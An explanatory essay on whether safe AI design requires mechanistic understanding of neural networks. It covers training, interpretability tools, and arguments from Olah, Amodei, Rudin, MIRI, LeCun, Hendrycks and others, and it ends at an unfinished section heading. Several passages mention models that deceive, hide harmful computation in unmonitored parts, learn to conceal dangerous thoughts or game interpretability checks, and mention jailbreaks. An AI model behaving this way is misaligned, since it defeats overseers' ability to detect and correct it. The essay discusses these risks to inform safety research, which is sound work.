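# Does safe AI design require understanding how neural networks work?

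## How neural networks are made and what understanding one means

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks, and the biggest have hundreds of billions of weights. Their developers choose the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the calculations) and the training objective (the score that training should improve). An automatic procedure, the optimiser, then sets the weights. A company can build, sell and improve a network without knowing how its weights produce its behaviour.

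A programmer who wants to know why ordinary software misbehaves can look for the lines responsible, because a person wrote them for a purpose. A trained network has no such lines. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Some researchers conclude that designing AI systems, including work on their safety, will stay close to guesswork until developers understand these mechanisms. They see the solution in interpretability, the research that tries to explain what a trained network computes by studying its internals. Others think that careful testing is enough, or that partial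 understanding will do, and still others think that developers should not build systems that nobody understands.

### How training works

Training repeats one small step many times. The network makes a prediction, and a formula turns the error into a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimiser uses the gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

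The smallest possible network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. Suppose *w* starts at 3 and the training data pair the input 2 with the correct output 10. The network predicts 6. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the correct output, it is 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* by 0.001 would lower the loss by about 0.016. The optimiser multiplies the gradient by a small step size, such as 0.05, and subtracts the result from the weight, giving 3 − (−0.8) = 3.8. Now the network predicts 7.6 and the loss is 5.76. One more step takes *w* to 4.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* closer to 5.

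With only one weight, anyone can see what the 5 does, even though no person typed it in. A language model is trained the same way, but it predicts a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

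*microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits a complete language model of this sort into 200 lines of code. The model has 4,192 weights, which start as random numbers, and it trains on 32,000 first names, one character at a time. Guessing uniformly among the 27 possible tokens gives a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps, the loss falls to 2.37, and the model produces invented names such as "kamon" and "karai". Anyone can read all 200 lines, but none of them contains a rule about which letters follow which, because whatever the model has learned about names is in its weights.

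The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how commercial developers train models in stages. Pre-training on text, images or sound takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the model, using either further chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a checker can verify. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, which they can do without looking inside the model.

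### Knowing what a network does, how it does it, and what training produces it

"Understanding" a neural network can mean at least three things. One is knowing its behaviour, or what it does with its inputs. Another is knowing its mechanism, or how its internal parts cause that behaviour. A third is knowing about its training, or which choices of data, architecture and settings lead to which sort of network. One small network shows how much someone can know of one kind while knowing little of another.

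Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the architecture that most current language models use, to add numbers modulo 113. This is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours: 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 hours past a full turn, so the answer is 13. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and could test it on all the rest. A tester could therefore know the network's answer to every possible question, which is never the case for a language model, and still have no idea how the network arrives at its answers.

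The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds by rotating. For a frequency *k*, it represents the number *a* by the cosine and sine of 2π*ka*/113, and does the same for *b*. It combines these with the standard trigonometric identities to get the cosine and sine of the angle for *a* + *b*. Then it scores every candidate answer *c* by the cosine of 2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113, summed over the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The correct answer scores highest because it is the only candidate for which all five cosines equal 1. For example, for 55 + 71 and the candidate 13, the difference is exactly 113, which is a whole number of turns at any frequency, so the total is 5 if the frequencies count equally. For the candidate 14, the cosines differ and the total is about −2.

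Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that this describes how the network works and isn't just a convenient summary of its answers. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies from the network's calculations, but performance improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

They also learned about training, which is a separate kind of understanding. The network soon got every training question right but failed on the others, which means it had memorised the answers. Accuracy on the unseen questions climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. It did not happen without regularisation, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. A person could know this training recipe and nothing else about the network. Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022,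 before anyone had worked out the addition algorithm.

Someone could know this network's mechanism and still be wrong about its behaviour. The rotation mechanism formed before accuracy on unseen questions jumped. Accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. A researcher who examined the network in between could have found the rotation mechanism, described it correctly, and concluded that the network could add, when it could not yet do so reliably. The finished weights also don't show how long training lasted or what weight decay the network's makers chose, so someone could work out the algorithm from a downloaded copy and still not know how to train another.

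Later work on the same family of tasks found that networks can reach the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues kept the training set fixed and made small changes to the settings and the random starting weights. Some networks learned the rotation method, which they named the Clock, while others learned a different procedure, the Pizza, or something more complex. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that Clock and Pizza networks use versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a regularly spaced set of candidates, and the answer is the candidate that the sets have in common. Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

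Researchers took longer to understand how small networks multiply modulo a prime number than how they add. The multiplication networks' internals looked like a dense mixture of every frequency, which researchers took for a messier algorithm than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mess came from the method of analysis. With a mathematical transform suited to multiplication, the internals become sparse and legible, and the network can be seen to use logarithms to convert multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. So for years, people could train these small networks and test them fully without having a good account of how they worked.

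### The vocabulary of interpretability

Behavioural testing evaluates a model by its outputs, including any reasoning it writes down. Interpretability research starts from the activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. At each stage of a large model, these form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

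A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers often look for features as directions in the space of activations. The further the activations lie along a direction, the more strongly that feature is present. Many neurons (the network's individual units) respond to several unrelated things, which makes features harder to find than if each neuron carried only one. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles but many more that are nearly at right angles, so a network can fit in extra features, though they interfere with each other somewhat. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to several things for other reasons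 too.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to undo superposition. It is trained to approximate the activations *h* as a combination of directions from a large dictionary, *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *D* is the dictionary and *z* lists how strongly each direction is active. Its training loss combines the squared error of the reconstruction with a penalty on the total size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. If the method works, the few directions that remain active for a given input are features a person can name.

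A circuit is a set of connected features and components that together carry out one identifiable computation. A well-known example uses attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one position in a text to another. Given the sequence ABABA, a model can predict B with the help of some heads that look for an earlier A and others that retrieve whatever followed it. Some researchers want to go beyond single circuits to reverse engineering, which means explaining all or nearly all of a network in terms a person can follow. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals.

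Two simpler tools, probes and steering, need no such decomposition. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is false. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. In steering, a researcher intervenes by adding a direction to the activations or subtracting one, then observes what the model does. A common way to find a direction for refusal is to take the average activations on requests the model refuses and subtract the average on requests it accepts. If adding or subtracting this direction changes the model's behaviour, the direction has some causal influence, though the change may come through side effects that nobody has traced.

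### What "mechanistic" means

Much of this research is called "mechanistic interpretability", a term people use in different ways. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn input into output. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals, causal or not. In the two cultural senses, the word refers either to work by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject out of concern about the dangers of AI, or to all interpretability research.

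Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits in image-recognition networks from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Confusion arose when researchers who used the term began applying it to language models, because others in that field had already been studying the models' internals for years under different names.

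The narrow technical sense of understanding matters for design, and the term "mechanistic understanding" is best reserved for it. Someone who knows only that a pattern in the activations accompanies a behaviour cannot predict what will happen if the pattern changes. A probe alone is therefore not enough, though a probe whose direction also steers the model comes closer. A few researchers require a complete causal path from input to output. Even the explanation of the heads that complete ABABA would not meet that standard, because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern. Sharkey and colleagues instead propose a practical test, under which people understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as designing better networks.

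### Deliberate design and the two questions

Deliberate design means using knowledge of why a system works to choose how to build it, so that its makers can predict the effects of a choice before they try it. Trial and error means trying many changes and keeping those that score well on tests, without knowing why they work. A developer who trains the addition network with ten different settings, and keeps the one with weight decay because it scored best on unseen questions, is using trial and error. If the developer knows that the network builds a rotation mechanism alongside its memorised answers, and that weight decay gradually removes those answers, they have a reason to expect that result in advance.

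The line between understanding a mechanism and knowing from experience what works is not sharp, because experience also supports predictions. Someone who has seen weight decay work for ten different moduli can reasonably expect it to work for an eleventh, even without knowing the mechanism. But that expectation depends on the eleventh case resembling the other ten, and the cases that matter most for safety often don't resemble earlier ones. Models in use receive inputs unlike anything in their training or tests, and an unnoticed fault could do the most harm in how they respond to those inputs (their generalisation).

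There are two questions to answer: whether the lack of mechanistic understanding makes the design of AI systems less deliberate and therefore less safe, and whether interpretability research deserves priority as the remedy. Even if the lack of understanding does make design less safe, interpretability may not deserve priority. Its tools may be unable to supply the understanding that designers lack, other safety work may reduce the danger more for the same effort, and better understanding may also help developers build dangerous systems sooner. Interpretability could still deserve priority if the lack of understanding doesn't affect design, since examining a finished model might catch faults that testing missed.

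## The argument that understanding must come first

The best-known form of this argument comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019. Olah had not written it up himself, so Evan Hubinger (2019) did so in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, after long discussions with him. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a person can.) Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments.

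### Replacing trial and error

In Hubinger's account, Olah thought that machine learning researchers made progress mainly by trial and error on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Hiring, promotion and tenure encouraged this because they depended on published papers, and a paper usually earned credit by setting a new benchmark record. Olah wanted researchers to find out why their models worked and use that knowledge to improve them. He also wanted much of the field to shift from building new models to cataloguing what existing ones do, for example by listing the circuits that recur in different networks.

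Designers who know why a model works should have a better idea of when it will fail. They can't learn this from a test score. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images. The word referred to the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's anatomy. The network could score well on images from the same source and then do badly at a hospital with different equipment. Someone who knew that the network relied on this word could predict the failure.

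Olah thought that understanding networks could help researchers design them, but that trial and error was very hard to beat. In the comments on Hubinger's post, he wrote that researchers typically learn from an experiment only whether the loss went up or down, and could learn far more by understanding the resulting model. His example was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place. A designer who wanted a network to handle curvature better might therefore add neurons there. But while his team was working this out, other researchers added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

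Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, thought that understanding a trained model's mechanism is very useful for safety, while understanding why some training choices work better than others mostly helps developers build more capable models. Olah replied that many people expect knowledge of trained models to lead to knowledge of how to design them. Deliberate design depends on that expectation being correct, because a designer has to choose the architecture and training data before there is a trained model to examine.

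Olah also expected understanding to change what researchers regard as normal. In 2019 it was normal to know nothing about how one's model worked inside. He compared this to a place where people have only ever built bridges by piling up wood. They might see no reason to worry about building a bigger one, but once they had seen someone analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when a builder skipped the analysis. Similarly, researchers who came to understand part of their models would start to find the rest alarming. This could make developers more careful even if interpretability never improved model designs.

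Neel Nanda, who led the study of the modular addition network, included both of Olah's effects among the 19 arguments for interpretability in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). He called them "Cultural shift 1", a better grasp of how models fail, and "Cultural shift 2", a greater awareness of how little anyone understands. A small discussion group rated the arguments and placed these two 14th and 16th. It gave the highest ratings to speeding up other safety research and to checking finished models for deception and other faults. Nanda cautioned that the ratings were quick impressions.

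Olah himself put deliberate design second among four ways interpretability could make AI safer, after auditing finished models. The other two were giving models feedback on how they reach their answers and "microscope AI", which means training a model to learn about the world and then extracting that knowledge without ever letting the model act.

### Shah's general argument

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave a more general argument in the comments on Hubinger's post. He was answering the worry that interpretability might bring AGI sooner, a risk that Olah was willing to take. Shah thought the case for understanding was the same in AI as in almost any other branch of science or engineering. His argument can run as follows:

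1. People who understand how things work, and put them together deliberately, tend to build things that are useful and do what they want. (Empirical)
2. People who put things together without that understanding tend to build things that don't work or that have unintended side effects. (Empirical)
3. AI is no exception to either rule. (Empirical)
4. The possible harms of better understanding, such as the earlier arrival of AGI, depend on longer and less certain chains of events than its direct benefits do, so they deserve less weight. (A judgement about how to weigh outcomes, though facts bear on it)

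**Conclusion:** It is good for people to understand AI better, even if AGI arrives sooner as a result.

The claim that AI is no exception looks doubtful, because trial and error has produced very capable models. Shah replied that trial and error works less well than it seems to, since outsiders never see the many failed attempts. However, when developers discard models that don't work, they get rid of unintended side effects only if their tests measure them. Developers who selected models this way would have kept the X-ray network.

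Shah's conclusion that more understanding is good is also weaker than the claim that understanding must come first. Most people who rely on testing could accept Shah's conclusion. Anyone who wants developers to wait for mechanistic understanding also has to argue that research can supply it, that no other method would control the side effects well enough, and that the remaining danger justifies the delay. The first two claims are empirical, while the third is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

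Ray Arnold, who had raised the worry about speed, questioned the low weight that Shah gave to indirect harms. He thought a little understanding might be more dangerous than none if it let people build general intelligence but not make it safe. Shah answered that this argument requires a more complicated story about the world, including an assumption about how close researchers already are to that dangerous middle ground. He added that if the story were true, researchers would seem bound to reach capable but unsafe systems before safe ones, and their best plan might be to hurry through that stage or work in secret. These odd implications made Shah suspicious of the story, but they don't show that it is false.

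Ben Pace (2019), in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, objected that the comparison with the rest of engineering leaves out the risk that a powerful AI system with the wrong goals, unlike a bridge, will look for weaknesses in its makers' controls and hide what it finds. Pace compared partial understanding to a prison where the staff can watch the inmates in one office block. The inmates will do better work in that block, but if they plan to dig a tunnel, they will dig it from the next one. Similarly, developers who can read part of a network can reward it for behaving well there, and any harmful computation may move to a part they can't read.

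Shah agreed that a hostile and powerful system would call for this sort of security, but he thought developers should avoid building one. They could make sure AI systems try to do what people want, limit how powerful the systems become, or not build them at all. He also said that his view assumes AI improves gradually, and that any method of catching hostile systems early would have to be very reliable. His reply therefore depends on developers being able to tell what a system is trying to do while it is still weak. Pace's objection is strongest if developers only partly understand the system.

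### The race between interpretability and capability

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which he founded with Olah and others, made the argument more urgently in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He repeated Olah's remark that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, like a gardener who chooses the species, the water and the trellis but can't predict the plant's exact shape.

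Amodei traced many of the dangers of AI to this opacity. Developers can't reliably predict harmful behaviour, so they struggle to rule it out. They also find it hard to prove that a model tends to deceive people or seek power, which leaves some people convinced by theoretical arguments and others unmoved. Asking the model doesn't help much, because a deceptive model may give a reassuring answer. Developers also can't list all the jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to reveal dangerous information, because they can only find them by trying them. If they could see what information a model contains and what leads it to reveal it, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

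Opacity also causes problems unrelated to catastrophe. Companies avoid using AI where a few mistakes could do great harm, and lenders can't use an opaque model for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain. Scientists may get accurate predictions about DNA or proteins from a model without learning any biology.

Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of the models. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it was "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He was willing to bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Even if both of Amodei's forecasts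 were right, the powerful systems could arrive several years before the tools for checking them.

He also thought the research still had far to go. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. To gain time, he proposed more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on exports of advanced chips to China. If democratic countries had a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to improve interpretability before they built the most powerful systems.

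Amodei's argument supports interpretability more directly than it supports deliberate design. He compared the tools he wanted to a medical scanner. Developers would scan a trained model, use ordinary training methods to fix any problems they found, and scan it again. They could do this while still choosing architectures and data by trial and error. He also didn't say that developers must stop if the tools aren't ready.

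Thomas McGrath of Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools, wants to change how developers design AI models. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), he describes the current cycle of training and testing as "guess-and-check". Developers change the training setup in ways they hope will help, then hope that their evaluations covered everything they care about. McGrath calls each training run an extremely expensive lottery ticket, because nobody knows in advance how a particular choice of data or objective will affect the model. He makes an exception for scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's overall performance improves with more data and computing power. Developers can use these to predict the effects of their choices only at the coarsest level; they can forecast a model's loss, for example, but not whether it will flatter its users.

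Amodei likened AI progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop. McGrath thinks developers have even less control than that, steering by a fogged rear-view mirror with a loose wheel, and only once every few hours. Goodfire's answer is to use knowledge of a model's internals during training, but Amodei warned against training on the results of interpretability tools, because a model might learn to pass the check without becoming safer. Both men have a commercial interest in interpretability. Goodfire exists to apply it, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it. Their description of training may still be right, but these interests are a reason to compare it with evidence of how developers actually make decisions.

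### Systems that people can read or verify from the start

A person can agree that relying on systems nobody understands is dangerous and still doubt that interpretability research is the solution. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models simple enough for people to read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her main reason is that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a judge or doctor can't tell which cases those are. Rudin is criticising second models that imitate the first one's outputs, so her point applies less directly to research on a network's own mechanisms. But a mechanistic account that leaves out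 part of the network isn't completely faithful to it either.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
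- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar error rates.

CORELS finds such rules by minimising a model's error rate on the training data plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, but the algorithm found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute.

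Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be opaque to be accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from being able to read the results and correct mistakes in the data. She acknowledges that readable models take more expert time and computation to build, and that companies can lose profits if customers can see and copy the formula. She therefore suggests a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

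The main reply is that this evidence comes mostly from structured data, such as tables of ages and prior offences, where each column already means something. A language model works with raw text, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can translate a novel or repair a large program. Rudin says that developers can make even image-recognition networks partly readable without losing accuracy, but that is a much weaker standard than three rules on a page. Her proposed rule would also not restrict most uses of today's leading language models, since it applies only if an equally good readable model exists. Her argument is strong for courts, lenders and hospitals that can use a simple model, but a company that used only simple models would give up most of what customers pay for.

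In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a way to use an opaque network without understanding it. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier has to prove that the system meets the specification, or at least calculate an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the specification would rule out sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. The machine would make a sequence only if the verifier could show that the risk was below a set limit, regardless of how the network had come up with the sequence.

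The strongest reason for this approach is that the world model may be much simpler than the network. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. It may be easier to write down what counts as a legal and acceptable move than to explain how the program chooses one. Dalrymple and colleagues also think their approach could cost less in the long run. Developers have to repeat expensive, thorough testing for every new model, which tempts them to test less carefully. Once they have a good specification and a working verifier, they could reuse both.

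A proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses, though. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for *n* steps according to the world model, but the model has a probability of up to ε of being wrong at each step. Then the probability that the system meets the specification in reality is at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a thousand and the system takes 1,000 steps, this minimum is only about 37%. Reducing ε to one in ten thousand raises it to about 90%. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes its assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

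The specification is harder to write for general-purpose systems. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a formal definition of harm and a model of what people will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, that the system never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would mean reading beliefs out of an opaque network, which is again an interpretability problem. The approach therefore suits machines with narrow jobs better than general assistants. A company that waited for a complete specification before selling an assistant would lose customers to competitors that didn't.

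### Not building what nobody understands

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) conclude that developers shouldn't build superhuman AI with current knowledge. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare modern AI with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant and roughly predicted the effect of changing it, but nobody can do this for a large language model.

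Yudkowsky and Soares support interpretability research and once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. They describe a 2024 demonstration in which the research lab Transluce examined a small language model that wrongly said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found strong activations connected with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program written by a person. He and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be.

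Their case rests on more than that guess. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that today's methods work because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. With a system much more intelligent than people, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to try again. MIRI doubts that even good interpretability tools would solve this. The abilities that would make such a system dangerous, like planning around obstacles, would also make it useful, so there may be no separate harmful part to remove. And if developers train a model until they no longer see dangerous thoughts, they may only have taught it to hide them. MIRI therefore wants governments to halt development.

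Critics mostly dispute how great the danger is. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and vague theory instead of evidence. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that the book greatly underestimates how easily people could keep control of AI. If either objection is right, opacity may still cause accidents without justifying a halt. But past experience can't show who is right, because nobody has yet had to control the kind of system MIRI fears.

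Competition also makes it hard to halt AI development. A company that stops alone loses its business while its rivals carry on, which is why MIRI appeals to governments, but governments compete too. Amodei expects any slowdown to be essentially impossible if the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time. He compares slowing down even the companies in democratic countries to trying to stop a freight train with a toe. He thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might just make that slowdown possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. If he is right, even people who want to halt AI development because AI is poorly understood may need interpretability research to succeed first.

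## The argument that testing is enough

Some researchers think developers can make an AI system safe without explaining how it works. Developers would test the system widely, fix the faults they found and test again. They would learn a lot about its behaviour and training but little or nothing about its mechanism.

### The dispute over alchemy

One version of this argument began with a speech in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht. Synced (2017) reported that Rahimi told the audience machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made real discoveries without a correct theory of chemistry, and Rahimi thought researchers were now collecting tricks that worked for reasons nobody knew. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," he wrote, as quoted in Live Science's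 *Google AI Expert*. But he wanted the systems that govern health care and public debate to rest on verifiable knowledge.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He explained this pattern by saying that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice.

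LeCun's most pointed example came from his own field. Nobody could prove that training a neural network would settle on a solution, though in practice it worked well. He said the lack of a proof led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods that had one. He compared them to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are somewhere else. If designers had to understand a method before using it, they would have rejected the one that turned out best.

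In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed up research and fix immediate problems. He said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experienced builders knew by intuition. Some of the remedies he and his colleagues proposed in 2018 were better tests, such as removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether the rest still works. Bownds (2018), quoting an article in *Science*, describes another test, "sliced analysis", which checks whether improving performance in one area makes it worse in another.

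Rahimi and LeCun were arguing about training methods more than about trained networks. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018) distinguishes the alchemy problem from the difficulty of explaining how a particular AI reached its conclusions. LeCun's history is also better evidence about usefulness than about safety. Tests of overall performance were enough to show that neural networks worked well, but they could have missed a rare and dangerous fault. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares machine learning to cryptography before it had a mathematical theory. That comparison suits safety better than the telescope does, because a cipher can resist every attack its makers try and still be broken by one they didn't think of.

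### Why a short explanation may not exist

LeCun thought theory would eventually catch up with practice, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic understanding will. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they describe large networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of interacting parts produce properties that a few parts alone would lack. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

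Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind is unlikely to capture everything a leading model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is around a billion times smaller. If a paragraph were enough, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. The modular addition network fits this argument. Researchers could explain it with a little trigonometry because addition is a simple task, one that doesn't require a neural network.

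Any shorter explanation has to leave something out. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where safety failures often occur.

Those who think testing is enough also think interpretability research has a poor record. Saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values, so the maps could hardly have shown what the network had learned. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different ones in another dataset. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but these components explained less when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing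 results. In one test, a simple baseline detected harmful intent better than the autoencoders did.

Hendrycks and Hiscott don't want to rely on testing alone, however. They favour representation engineering, which probes and steers patterns across many neurons, such as those for honesty, without requiring a causal account of how the network works. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he has a stake in the comparison.

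The argument from size counts against a short explanation of everything a model does, but safety engineers often need to know much less than that. The X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable" takes one sentence to explain, and knowing about it is enough to predict a failure. Dmitry Vaintrob makes a related point in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, using bridges as an example. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge is stable by treating it as balls and rods. They can ignore the crystals in the steel because these affect the bridge only through a few larger-scale quantities, such as strain and heat. If networks work similarly, researchers might be able to check each word a model writes for deception by looking at a handful of high-level processes. Vaintrob offers this as a plausible story, not a prediction.

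Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider this an unproven assumption. Philosophy alone can't settle the question, since the answer may differ between behaviours.

### Reaching safety goals by other means

Even if researchers can extract explanations, they may not need them. In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël, the AI safety researcher Vaintrob was replying to, rejected nearly all the arguments on Nanda's list for interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël thought that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

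To find out whether a model is deceptive, for example, he would use prompts meant to expose deception, check its answers for consistency and read its written reasoning. Researchers had already found jailbreaks that worked on leading models without explaining anything inside them. He thought working on regulation was a more direct way to get companies and governments to cooperate. He also doubted that interpretability helped predict what future models could do. The image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't spell words in its pictures, but two months later another, Imagen, could, and nobody had needed to study the mechanism.

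He also criticised the plan to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones, arguing that a feature isn't dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to guns might help a model plan violence, or only help it recognise a gun. A model's awareness of its own situation probably draws on features for the date, its location and what its users need. Removing these would make the model less useful.

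Charbel-Raphaël also pointed out that explanations usually come after the discovery, as they did with grokking. Similarly, ordinary measurements revealed that language models suddenly learn during training to continue patterns such as ABABA, while studying the internals showed which attention heads appeared at the same time. The point about timing is a good objection to the claim that interpretability already lets designers predict what training will produce. It is a weaker objection to using interpretability to find faults, since an explanation of one failure can suggest where to look for others.

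Some of Charbel-Raphaël's factual claims are now out of date. He wrote that interpretability had been mostly useless for discovering facts about the world, but Schut and colleagues have since extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and helped expert players learn them. In a later review of his arguments, Charbel-Raphaël said that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and that he may have been wrong to call the plan to list features doomed. He also said he had been overconfident in treating steering as little more than a new form of prompting. He now thought it was "a little bit too strong" to say that detecting deception with interpretability was out of reach, and he no longer thought that useful results would be too dangerous to publish. However, he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical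 task on a realistic model.

His own alternative also depends on a factual claim. He expected models to write out complicated reasoning in English, where people could monitor it. Such monitoring becomes less reliable as models learn to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Comparing interpretability with other tools

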